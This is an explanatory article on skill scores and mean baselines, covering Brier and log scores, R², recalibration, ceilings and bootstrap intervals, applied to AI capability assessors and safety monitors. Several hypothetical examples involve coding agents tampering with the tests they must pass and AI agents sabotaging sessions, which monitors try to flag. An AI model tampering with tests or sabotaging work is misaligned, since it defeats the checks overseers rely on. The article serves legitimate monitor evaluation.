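# Skill scores against a mean baseline: testing whether AI capability predictors and safety monitors add information

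## What is a skill score, and why compare a predictor with the mean?

A skill score measures how much of a simple forecast's error a predictor removes. The simple forecast, or baseline, is often the average outcome, repeated for every case. A perfect predictor scores 1, a predictor that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and hydrologists, economists and machine-learning researchers use it under different names.

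In AI research, the score can test capability predictors and safety monitors. A capability predictor is a model, formula or person that predicts how well an AI system will do on a task, a benchmark or a training run. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictors, includes "assessors", programs that estimate whether a language model will succeed on a particular question before the model receives it. A safety monitor reads an AI's inputs, outputs or actions and gives a score or probability for whether misbehaviour has occurred or will occur. For example, a second language model might read the log of a coding agent's session and estimate the probability that the agent tampered with the tests it had to pass.

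The raw scores of such tools mean little without knowing what a constant guess would score. If misbehaviour occurs in 5% of logs, a monitor that classifies 95% of them correctly is no more accurate than one that never raises an alarm. Similarly, suppose an assessor's probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.09. If the language model solves half the questions, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, and the assessor removes most of that error. But if the model solves one question in ten, always predicting 0.1 also gives an error of 0.09, so the assessor adds nothing.

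*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, gives a real example. Its forecasts of whether a word would appear in a given community in a given year had an error of 0.067. That error is small largely because the word appeared in 90.2% of cases, so always forecasting 0.902 would give an error of only 0.088. The forecasts' error was about a quarter lower than that.

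### The formula

The Australian Water Information Dictionary, in its entry *skill score*, gives the general form:

skill score = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

The numerator is the predictor's gain over the baseline, and the denominator is the largest gain possible. The formula works whether high or low scores are better, because the signs cancel. A made-up year of daily rain forecasts from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research shows how the formula applies to accuracy. The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on 105 days, so someone who said "no rain" every morning would have been right on 260, or 71%. The skill score against that baseline is (304 − 260) / (365 − 260) = 0.42. The working group also points out that forecasts can become more accurate just because the weather is easier to forecast. Similarly,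 an assessor's accuracy can rise because a language model has become so good that it rarely fails a question.

For any measure of error a perfect predictor scores 0, and the formula shrinks to one minus a ratio:

skill score = 1 − (predictor's error / baseline's error)

We can measure error with the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If the baseline predicts the mean, its error is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, which is their variance. The skill score is then 1 − MSE/variance, the proportion of variance explained, or R².

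### Why the mean?

The mean is the best that a constant can do under squared error. To see this, write each outcome's distance from a constant c as (y − ȳ) + (ȳ − c), where ȳ is the mean outcome, then square and average:

average of (y − c)² = average of (y − ȳ)² + (ȳ − c)²

The cross term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term on the right is the variance, which does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals the mean.

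So a predictor with an MSE below the variance must make predictions that differ between cases and tend to be higher where the outcomes are higher. Comparing it with the mean therefore tests whether its predictions contain information about individual cases, although in a small sample a predictor can beat the mean by luck.

The argument depends on using squared error. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) explains that squared error is the loss for predicting a mean and absolute error is the loss for predicting a median. For absolute error, the best constant is therefore the median, and the mean would be needlessly easy to beat when the data are skewed. The baseline also involves some hindsight, because nobody knows the mean of the outcomes before they happen. A forecaster who really did issue a constant would usually have a mean squared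 error slightly above the variance.

### Scoring probabilities

Many predictors and most monitors give probabilities. The Brier score is the MSE of those probabilities, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. They differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then occurs gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6 on that case. At 0.1%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score, which has no upper limit, rises to 6.9.

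Both are strictly proper scoring rules. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a weather study that uses the two side by side, defines the term: the expected score is at its best when the stated probability equals the true one, and at no other value. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

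q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

and the last term vanishes only at f = q. Honesty is the best policy for the forecaster, in other words. That is easy to lose. Under absolute error the expected score is q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f, and a forecaster who believes that the chance is 30% does best by stating zero. An evaluator who used absolute error would therefore prefer a monitor that threw away its doubts.

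The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs. Call it p, and consider a forecaster who states p every time. In a share p of cases the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². In the remaining 1 − p it does not, and the squared error is p². The forecaster's Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is where the figures of 0.25 and 0.09 above come from, with p at one half and at one tenth. It is also the variance of an outcome coded 0 or 1. The Brier skill score, 1 − Brier/p(1 − p), is thus the same thing as R² for yes-or-no events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, reports it in this form. One can build a skill score from the log score too. The base-rate guesser's error is then −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy of the event.

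The Brier score is strictly proper, but the working group on forecast verification lists the Brier skill score as not strictly proper. The skill score's denominator depends on the same outcomes the forecaster is trying to predict, so a forecaster could in principle raise their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. This effect shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

### Five tasks by hand

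Suppose an assessor states the probability that an AI system will complete each of five tasks, and the system completes only the first three. The mean baseline is a probability of 0.6 for each task.

| Task | Outcome | Assessor's probability | Assessor's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
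| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The baseline's average error matches p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.24 = 0.625, so the assessor's average error is five eighths lower than the baseline's. An error of 0.09 is a good result here, but it was no better than the baseline when the system solved one task in ten. The assessor can have a positive skill score despite doing worse than the baseline on task C, because the score compares only average errors.

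With the log score, the assessor averages 0.32 and the baseline 0.67, so the assessor's skill is 0.52. The two skill figures measure slightly different things, and neither is the single correct one, so a skill score needs to be stated with both its scoring rule and its baseline.

### One quantity under several names

Brier (1950) proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* while at the U.S. Weather Bureau. By his account, people in the field had been arguing about verification for more than half a century. He was concerned that forecasters hedged, announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. In his example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. He added the squared errors for both categories, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his values are twice the modern ones. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and Brier showed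 that the best constant forecast was the observed frequency, 0.3, which scored 0.42. He did not calculate the ratio of the two scores, but it gives a skill score of 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55, in which the factor of two cancels. He also recognized that the forecaster could not have known the observed frequency in advance, and noted that a constant forecast of 0.2, the long-run rain frequency in his example, would have scored 0.44.

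*A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) describes the score as one of the most widely used for rain probabilities, and the National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist who did much to develop the theory of forecast verification, worked on skill scores for both probabilities and quantities. In 1973 he split the Brier score into parts that separate calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. For quantities such as temperature, weather forecasters call 1 − MSE/variance the "reduction of variance".

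Hydrologists arrived at the same expression separately. In 1970 Nash and Sutcliffe, who were studying models that predict river flow from rainfall, measured a model's "efficiency" as the share of the variance in observed flow that it accounted for. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, write the formula as one minus the model's MSE divided by the MSE of always predicting the mean flow, and credit Murphy with defining it as a skill score in 1988. Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, look for social reasons for its adoption because, they say, hydrologists often take its prominence for granted.

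In *Comment on Williams (2025)*, Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) respond to a complaint that the efficiency mixes up a model's accuracy with the variability of the river, and they call the concerns about its widespread use valid. The complaint is arithmetically correct, since an MSE of 10 gives a score of 0.8 if the variance is 50 and 0.2 if it is 12.5. This is a drawback for someone planning a flood barrier, who cares about the size of the error, but the variance has to be in the formula to test whether the model predicts better than the mean.

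In statistics and finance, a skill score against the mean is called out-of-sample R². "Out-of-sample" means that the model is tested on cases that were not used to fit it. In *The out-of-sample R²* (2023), Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere define it as a comparison between a prediction model and a null model that uses only the average outcome, and note that it can be negative. They treat it as the counterpart of a measure that Campbell and Thompson used in 2008 for forecasts of stock returns, where the baseline is the average return up to the date of the forecast.

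Reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, uses a similar measure called "explained variance". The predictor is a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an agent will go on to collect from its present position. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, found on two benchmarks for language agents that a standard critic's explained variance drops as the end of the task gets further away. Their formula for a critic that predicts task success divides the variance of the errors, rather than their mean square, by the variance of the outcomes. A critic that is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere therefore gets a perfect score, because its errors have no variance. Explained variance equals the skill score only when the errors average zero. Liu and colleagues in effect correct for this by multiplying explained variance by a Brier skill score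 against the success rate of the current batch.

The same name can also refer to different quantities. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents forecast world events, reports a "Brier skill score" that assigns zero to abstaining and doesn't use a base rate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses a calibrated external forecast as the baseline. On 4,974 forecasting questions, the best language model working alone had a Brier score of 0.095, against 0.076 for the baseline, which gives a Brier skill score of −25%. This negative score doesn't show that the model did worse than a constant guess. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which has language models forecast training runs, measures skill against repeating the last observed value.

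### Squared correlation

The skill score is most often confused with the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes, which many authors also call R². Correlation measures how closely the points lie to their best-fitting straight line, while the skill score measures how closely they lie to the line on which prediction equals outcome. The table compares the three quantities on the five tasks above and on ten temperature forecasts from the forecast-verification group's guide, first as issued and then after a deliberate distortion.

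| Predictions | Skill score | Explained variance | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, as stated | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Five tasks, every probability halved | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Ten temperatures, as issued | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Ten temperatures, 10 °C added to each | −1.48 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Adding ten degrees to every temperature forecast makes the forecasts worse but leaves their correlation with the weather unchanged. Squared correlation is the R² that predictions would reach if someone fitted a straight line from them to the outcomes once the outcomes were known. It measures how well a predictor might perform after that correction, which is useful to a developer who has the data to make it. Someone who has to act on the predictions as they arrive needs the skill score. "Variance explained" describes a predictor's performance fairly only if it is computed from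 the predictions as issued.

The two quantities share a name because they are equal when an analyst fits a straight line by least squares and scores it on the same data. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows that the equality no longer holds when the model predicts cases left out of the fit. She examines a study that tried to predict the personality of 624 people from 1,821 measures of their smartphone use and reported correlations of 0.20 to 0.40 on held-out data. She calculates that, with that design, ordinary least squares could not have been expected to beat the sample mean, but ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted coefficients towards zero, could.

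## What does a positive, zero or negative score show?

The gap between a squared correlation and a skill score has two causes: forecasts can be too high or too low on average, and they can vary too much or too little. In 1988 Murphy worked out exactly how much each of these costs. The documentation of climpred, a software library for evaluating climate predictions, includes his formula:

skill score = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((mean forecast − mean outcome)/s_o)²

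Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and s_f and s_o are their respective standard deviations. The formula subtracts two penalties from r². The spread penalty is (r − s_f/s_o)², and the bias penalty is the difference between the mean forecast and the mean outcome, divided by s_o and then squared.

To derive it, write out the mean squared error in terms of the same quantities:

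MSE = (mean forecast − mean outcome)² + s_f² + s_o² − 2r·s_f·s_o

Dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the outcomes, s_o², and subtracting the result from 1 gives 2r(s_f/s_o) − (s_f/s_o)² minus the bias penalty. The first two terms equal r² − (r − s_f/s_o)².

Suppose four AI systems score 10, 20, 30 and 40% on a benchmark, so the mean is 25% and the variance is 125. The table applies the formula to five sets of forecasts for these systems.

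| Forecasts | Correlation | Squared correlation | Spread penalty | Bias penalty | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50, 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| 19, 7, 43, 31 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 10, 40, 30 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 22, 16, 34, 28 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The forecasts of 30, 40, 50 and 60 are each 20 points too high. Their MSE is 400, more than three times the variance, so someone who needs the actual percentages would do better assuming 25 for every system. But they get every difference between the systems right, and subtracting 20 from each makes them perfect. The reversed forecasts of 40, 30, 20 and 10 score even worse, yet subtracting each from 50 makes them perfect too. Forecasts with a negative score are therefore unusable as issued, but they may still contain information.

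A score of zero is also ambiguous. Someone could get it by forecasting 25, the mean, for all four systems without knowing anything about them. The forecasts 19, 7, 43 and 31 also score zero, even though they correctly separate the two weaker systems from the two stronger ones, because they are too far from the mean. Moving each one halfway back towards 25 gives 22, 16, 34 and 28, which score 0.36, the highest score possible with a correlation of 0.6.

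In general, unbiased forecasts score best when s_f/s_o equals r, and their score falls to zero when the ratio is twice r. So unless the correlation is perfect, the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes. Mayer and Yang (2024) note in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, a paper on solar power, that forecasts tuned to minimise squared error always lack extreme values. Forecasts with a realistic-looking mixture of high and low numbers will score lower.

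A positive score is easier to interpret. Neither penalty can be negative, so the skill score cannot exceed the squared correlation. A score of 0.25 therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.5 on the cases scored.

### Recalibration

An evaluator would have to know the outcomes to subtract exactly 20 from the first set of forecasts, but can estimate the correction from the same predictor's forecasts for earlier systems. If those were 18 points too high on average, subtracting 18 from the new forecasts gives 12, 22, 32 and 42. The MSE falls from 400 to 4, and the skill score rises from −2.2 to 0.97. Learning a predictor's systematic errors from one set of cases and removing them from another is called recalibration. Evaluators usually do this by fitting a straight line from forecasts to outcomes, which corrects the spread of the forecasts as well as their bias.

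Recalibration works only if the errors persist. If the predictor's developer had fixed the bias in the meantime, so that the new forecasts were 10, 20, 30 and 40, the same subtraction would turn a perfect score into −1.6. The correction must also be scored on separate data, because on the cases used to fit the line the score is r², which Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, regard as potential rather than actual skill.

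Mayer and Yang compared 32,400 ways of turning weather forecasts into next-day forecasts of solar power output, over a full year. Their skill score used the root mean squared error, and the baseline was a weighted mix of the average and the last observed value. The forecasts with the lowest squared error scored 36.1%, and those with the lowest absolute error scored 33.7%. With an ideal straight-line correction, they would have scored 36.4% and 36.1%. Nearly all of the original difference therefore came from which error the forecasts were tuned to reduce, not from their information about the weather. Some badly biased forecasts would also have scored high after this correction, and Mayer and Yang warn against treating such potential scores as actual skill.

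Publishing the components along with the total is useful because a developer who sees only a score of −2.2 might abandon a predictor that just needs its bias subtracted. A verification standard for long-range weather forecasts on the Met Office website calls for the components, including significance estimates for the correlation, variance and bias terms.

### The same breakdown for probabilities

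Murphy's earlier breakdown of the Brier score, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

To calculate it, put all the cases with the same stated probability into one group and find how often the event happened in each group. Calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability, is the average squared difference between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared difference between a group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. Both averages weight each group by its size. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is the Brier score of the mean baseline. Dividing by it gives

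Brier skill score = (resolution − calibration error) / outcome uncertainty

so the score is positive exactly when resolution is larger than calibration error.

Suppose an AI system has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and a 30% chance on each of another 100, and that it solves 70 of the first group and 30 of the second. An assessor sorts every task into the right group but is overconfident, giving probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each group's success rate is 0.2 away from the stated probability, so the calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. Each rate is also 0.2 away from the base rate of 0.5, so the resolution is 0.04 too. The two terms cancel, so the skill score is zero even though the assessor can tell the groups apart. If the evaluator learns from other tasks to replace 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3, the calibration error disappears and the score rises to 0.04/0.25 = 0.16.

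Zhu and Ebert, in training material on forecast verification, explain that a statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. An assessor that gives the same probability to easy and hard tasks needs new information about the tasks. Separating calibration from resolution therefore helps in deciding what to do about a bad score.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that subtracting scores gives the same parts. In the example, the Brier score is 0.25 for the assessor's original probabilities, 0.21 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for the base rate. Calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated one, and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated one. The method also works for other scores. Under the log score, the overconfident assessor does worse than the base rate, with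 a skill of −0.10, and recalibration raises that skill to 0.12. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that being better informed improves the resolution term of any proper score.

The calculation is misleading when a predictor seldom repeats a probability. In the previous section's five-task example, the assessor stated five different probabilities, so each group would contain one task and have an observed frequency of 0 or 1. Replacing the stated probabilities with those frequencies would give a perfect score, even if the five probabilities had been chosen at random. Evaluators therefore group similar probabilities into bins or fit a smooth curve. Even then, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, decomposing the score on a sample gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach.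 Evaluators need separate data to estimate that score, for the same reason they need it to test a fitted line.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) applies Murphy's breakdown to language models' judgments of their own answers. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks, then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. The confidence ratings were persistently too optimistic, and the effort ratings less so. The paper measures discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open-source ones. Some of this gain comes from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, although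 effort and ability were usually the best. An effort rating can help separate right answers from wrong ones, but it is not a probability and has to be converted into one before it can be given a Brier score.

### The highest score anyone could get

In the example with 200 tasks, the recalibrated assessor gave the exact chance of success on every task and still scored only 0.16. No predictor could do better on average without knowing how the individual attempts would turn out. A skill score of 1 requires predicting every outcome with certainty, but many outcomes are partly random.

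To find the ceiling, let p be the true probability in one case and p̄ the average of p over all cases. A forecaster who states p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The average over all cases is p̄ minus the average of p². Since the average of p² equals p̄² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the true probabilities, this gives

perfect forecaster's expected Brier score = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

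The baseline's score is p̄(1 − p̄), apart from sampling error. The highest skill score one can expect is therefore

ceiling = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If half the tasks have a success probability of 0.7 and half 0.3, Var(p) is 0.04 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25, so the ceiling is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. A predictor that scores 0.10 on these tasks has captured more than 60% of what anyone could know in advance, even though 0.10 looks low on a scale that runs to 1. The ceiling can be much lower at very low base rates.

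*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) describes five ways clinical researchers misread the score. One is to assume that a model is useless if its Brier score is close to the baseline's. Hoessly proves that a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is never higher than the baseline's, and equals it only when every case has the same probability. He also simulated outcomes from known probabilities, including some from models of smoking and osteoporosis that he fitted to a US health survey. The ceilings in the table follow from his results, except for the two-group example above.

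| True probabilities | Average | Baseline's Brier score | Perfect forecaster's Brier score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Loosely bunched around 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Half at 0.7, half at 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.16 |
| Smoking | 0.26 | 0.194 | 0.168 | 0.13 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.07 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.17 |

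A worse model can also have a lower Brier score than a better one when they predict different outcomes. When Hoessly added 0.1 to every osteoporosis probability, the distorted forecasts scored 0.064, far below the 0.168 of perfect smoking forecasts. Skill scores put these two in the right order, because the distorted osteoporosis forecasts barely beat their own baseline. But a worse forecaster can have a higher skill score too. With true probabilities evenly distributed from 0 to 1, forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a Brier score of 0.179 and so a skill score of 0.28. Perfect forecasts had a skill score of only 0.20 when the true probabilities were bunched around 0.5, even though the base rate was 50% in both cases. So if an assessor has a higher skill score on one benchmark than on another, the first benchmark may just have a wider mix of easy and hard questions.

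Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, goes further, arguing that skill scores built from the Brier and log scores are biased and often misleading, and that replacing the original scores with them loses useful information. His objection is a good reason to print the predictor's and baseline's errors next to the ratio, but a weaker reason to drop the ratio, since the raw error has the problems Hoessly describes.

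In medicine the ceiling is usually unknown, because each patient is unique and either has the disease or doesn't. AI evaluators can often estimate it, because many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random. An evaluator can run such a system on the same task many times and estimate its chance of success. With ten runs per task in the 70/30 example, the observed success rates would have a variance of about 0.061, of which 0.021 is due to chance (0.7 × 0.3 / 10). An evaluator who didn't subtract the chance variance would put the ceiling at 0.24 instead of 0.16.

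The number of runs also changes what a score means. If the outcome to predict is the success rate over ten runs, a perfect forecaster's MSE is 0.021 against a variance of 0.061, so the ceiling rises to 0.66, even though the forecaster knows no more about the tasks than before. Skill scores for single attempts are therefore not comparable with skill scores for averages over repeated attempts, even for the same predictor, AI system and tasks.

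### Does a score above zero mean added information?

If a predictor's values are unrelated to the outcomes, their correlation averages zero over many samples, but the penalties for spread and bias remain, so the predictor scores above zero on held-out data only by chance. Chance can also give a good predictor a negative score. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 cases and true probabilities between 0 and 0.2, forecasts equal to the true probabilities scored worse than the observed base rate about 6% of the time. A positive score on the data used to build the predictor is not evidence of skill, because fitting to chance patterns can produce one.

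What a positive score shows also depends on the baseline. Siegert used an extension of the Brier score to whole probability distributions to evaluate temperature forecasts for 27 European summers, after removing a known warm bias. The forecasts' skill was about 0.36 against the distribution of temperatures over all the years, but about 0.23 against forecasts based on the previous summer's temperature. Similarly, if all the easy tasks in the 70/30 example come from one benchmark and all the hard ones from another, an assessor can score 0.16 by recognising which benchmark a task comes from. It would score zero against a baseline that predicts each benchmark's own average.

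A positive score does not show what causes the outcome. A safety monitor might score well because coding agents tamper with tests more often in long sessions and the monitor assigns a higher probability of tampering to long logs. If difficult tasks cause both the long sessions and the tampering, cutting sessions short might not prevent any tampering. It would also remove the pattern that the monitor's score depended on.

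The sign of a skill score doesn't determine whether forecasts are useful. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes the quality of forecasts, meaning how closely they match what happened, from their value, meaning the benefit to people who use them to make decisions. Suppose a company will give a task to an AI system only if the chance of success is above 80%. The assessor that correctly states 0.7 and 0.3 has the highest possible skill score, but it doesn't help this company, which would reject every task with or without it. If the threshold were 60%, the company would accept half the tasks using the assessor and none using the base rate. A buyer who only wants the best of the four AI systems can choose correctly using the forecasts of 30, 40, 50 and 60, even though their skill score is −2.2.

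Squared error also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. Hoessly discusses an event with a true probability of 10% and two wrong forecasts of it, 0% and 25%. The forecast of 0% has the better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125, because it is closer to the truth. But if the event is sabotage by an AI agent and a human checks every session with a stated risk above 5%, only the forecast of 25% leads to a check.

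## How is the score estimated on new data?

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to predict AI systems' benchmark scores from the computing power used to train them. Least squares chooses the line with the smallest mean squared error on the fitting data. One of the possible lines is the mean baseline, a flat line at the average score, so the chosen line can't do worse than the baseline on that data, and its skill score there can't be negative. This holds for any least-squares fit with an intercept, even if its inputs are unrelated to the outcome.

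Irrelevant inputs raise a linear regression's score on the data used to fit it. With k irrelevant inputs and n cases, the score averages k/(n − 1), so five columns of random numbers will explain about 26% of the variance in 20 benchmark scores on average, and 19 columns will explain all of it. On new cases, the same regression does worse on average than the training mean, which is the average outcome in the fitting data. If the inputs are normally distributed, the regression's expected squared error is (n − 2)/(n − k − 2) times that of the training mean. For five inputs and 20 cases, the ratio is 18/13, which gives a skill score of −0.38.

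Evaluators therefore need held-out data, meaning cases not used to build, tune or select the predictor. If they have too few cases to set some aside, they can use cross-validation. They divide the cases into, say, ten "folds", fit the predictor on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been predicted from the other nine. Related cases belong in the same fold, because if the fitting data include a language model and the test fold includes a slightly updated version of it, the predictor can do well by repeating the earlier version's result.

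Hawinkel and colleagues compared ways of turning these predictions into a score. In their simulations with a single input, pooling the squared errors from all the folds before dividing gave an unbiased estimate. Scoring each fold against its own variance and then averaging the scores gave estimates that were far too low in small samples. For example, a fold might contain just two tasks, on which an AI system succeeds 50% and 52% of the time. If the model predicts 55% and 47%, its MSE is 25 and the variance is 1, so the fold scores −24. No other fold can offset that score, because the maximum is 1.

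### Which mean?

The mean of the test outcomes is the best constant in hindsight, but a forecaster could only have used the training mean. The first section showed that a constant's MSE is the variance plus its squared distance from the mean. Measured against the test mean, the training mean therefore scores

−(training mean − test mean)² / test variance

which is negative unless the two means are equal. If both sets come from a population with variance σ², the training mean of n cases has a sampling variance of σ²/n, and the test mean of m cases has one of σ²/m. The expected squared gap between them is σ²(1/n + 1/m). The variance of the test outcomes around their own mean averages σ²(1 − 1/m), so

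training mean's expected score ≈ −(1/n + 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With 20 training and 20 test cases, the training mean scores −0.1/0.95, or about −0.1, against the test mean. A predictor that scores −0.05 in a study of that size has probably beaten the training mean, the only average available when the predictions were made. With 200 cases in each set, the training mean scores about −0.01, so it hardly matters which mean is the baseline.

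More data don't close the gap if the average has changed. Suppose an AI system solved 30% of the training tasks and its successor solves 60% of the test tasks. The test variance is 0.24, and the training mean's error is 0.24 + 0.3² = 0.33. Guessing 0.5 for every task gives an error of 0.25, so its skill score is 0.24 against the training mean and −0.04 against the test mean. The guess was better than relying on the old average, but it contained no information about which tasks the system would solve. The training mean is the right baseline for deciding whether a forecast would have helped its user, while the test mean is a stricter check of whether the forecast distinguishes between cases. If the two scores differ much, an evaluator should report both.

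Practice varies between fields. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, uses the test mean. Its Brier skill score compares the model with the event's average frequency over all dates and places in the evaluation data.

In finance, the baseline is instead the average return up to the forecast date, which investors could have known at the time. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, also fit the forecasting regression only to data from before that date. Their average uses returns back to 1871, earlier than the data for many of the predictors begin. They accept that this gives the average an advantage, because investors would have had it too. For monthly returns, only two of four valuation ratios and two of five interest-rate variables beat the average. Regressions fitted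 to short records sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. In the early 1930s, share prices were very low relative to earnings, which should have led to a forecast of high returns, but the regression forecast that shares would do worse than safe assets. Replacing coefficients with the wrong sign and negative forecasts with zero never lowered a predictor's score and nearly always raised it.

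### The ratio and the difference

One of Wheatcroft's three criticisms of skill scores is that a perfect score is often unattainable, because of the ceiling described in the previous section. He would rather divide by the gain a perfect probability forecast would make, but says nobody can expect to know it. For AI systems, repeated runs can often provide an estimate of that gain.

Wheatcroft also shows that the ratio is biased. Suppose a predictor and a baseline both have a long-run error of 1. In a small sample, the predictor's error is again 1, while the baseline's is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The skill score is then either −1 or 0.33, which averages −0.33 even though neither forecaster is better. The difference between their errors averages zero. For two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent and normally distributed, Wheatcroft finds that the ratio of their mean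 squared errors over N cases averages N/(N − 2). The expected skill score is therefore −2/(N − 2), or −0.11 for 20 cases and −0.02 for 100.

The bias is probably smaller when the baseline is the mean, because the two sets of errors are strongly correlated. An uninformative predictor tends to do badly on the same cases as the mean, so a sample with more of those cases raises both errors and barely changes their ratio. Hawinkel and colleagues found a correlation close to 1 between the two average errors when the inputs had no predictive value.

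Wheatcroft's remaining criticism is that the ratio is hard to interpret. With base-2 logarithms, the difference between two log scores is the average number of bits gained, and a gain of one bit means the forecasts typically gave twice as much probability to what happened. The gain that corresponds to a skill score of 20% depends on the baseline's score. At a base rate of 50%, the baseline's log score is 1 bit, so the gain is 0.2 bits, or about 15% more probability on the actual outcome. At a base rate of 1.3%, the baseline's score is 0.1 bits, so the gain is only 0.02 bits, or about 1.4% more probability.

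He concludes that forecasters should report raw scores and the difference between them. The difference is better for testing whether a gain could be due to chance, but it should still be reported with the ratio, because the same difference can be a small or large share of the baseline's error. A gain of 0.01 in Brier score removes 4% of that error when the base rate is 50%, and about half of it when the base rate is 2%.

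### An interval for the gain

Suppose an assessor predicts an AI system's success on 120 tasks, 20 from each of six families. The baseline is the success rate on earlier tasks.

| Task family | Baseline's Brier score | Assessor's Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Web research | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Debugging | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Data cleaning | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
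| Security | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Translation | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The skill score is 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. To find out how much it depends on which families happened to be in the test, an evaluator can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw six families at random from the six, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 tasks of each family drawn, with both the assessor's and the baseline's error on every task.
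3. Average the errors and record the gain and the skill score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

Here the range is about 0.01 to 0.07.

The evaluator draws whole families because tasks within a family are alike. An assessor that predicts one spreadsheet task well probably predicts the others well, so 20 of them give less information than 20 independent tasks. If the gains on two tasks from the same family have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average gain is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for independent tasks. The 120 tasks then give as much information as 25 independent ones, and an interval that ignored the families would be less than half as wide as it should be. The right group to resample depends on the claim. To show that a predictor works on new AI models, the evaluator should resample model lineages,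 keeping all the versions and sizes of a model together.

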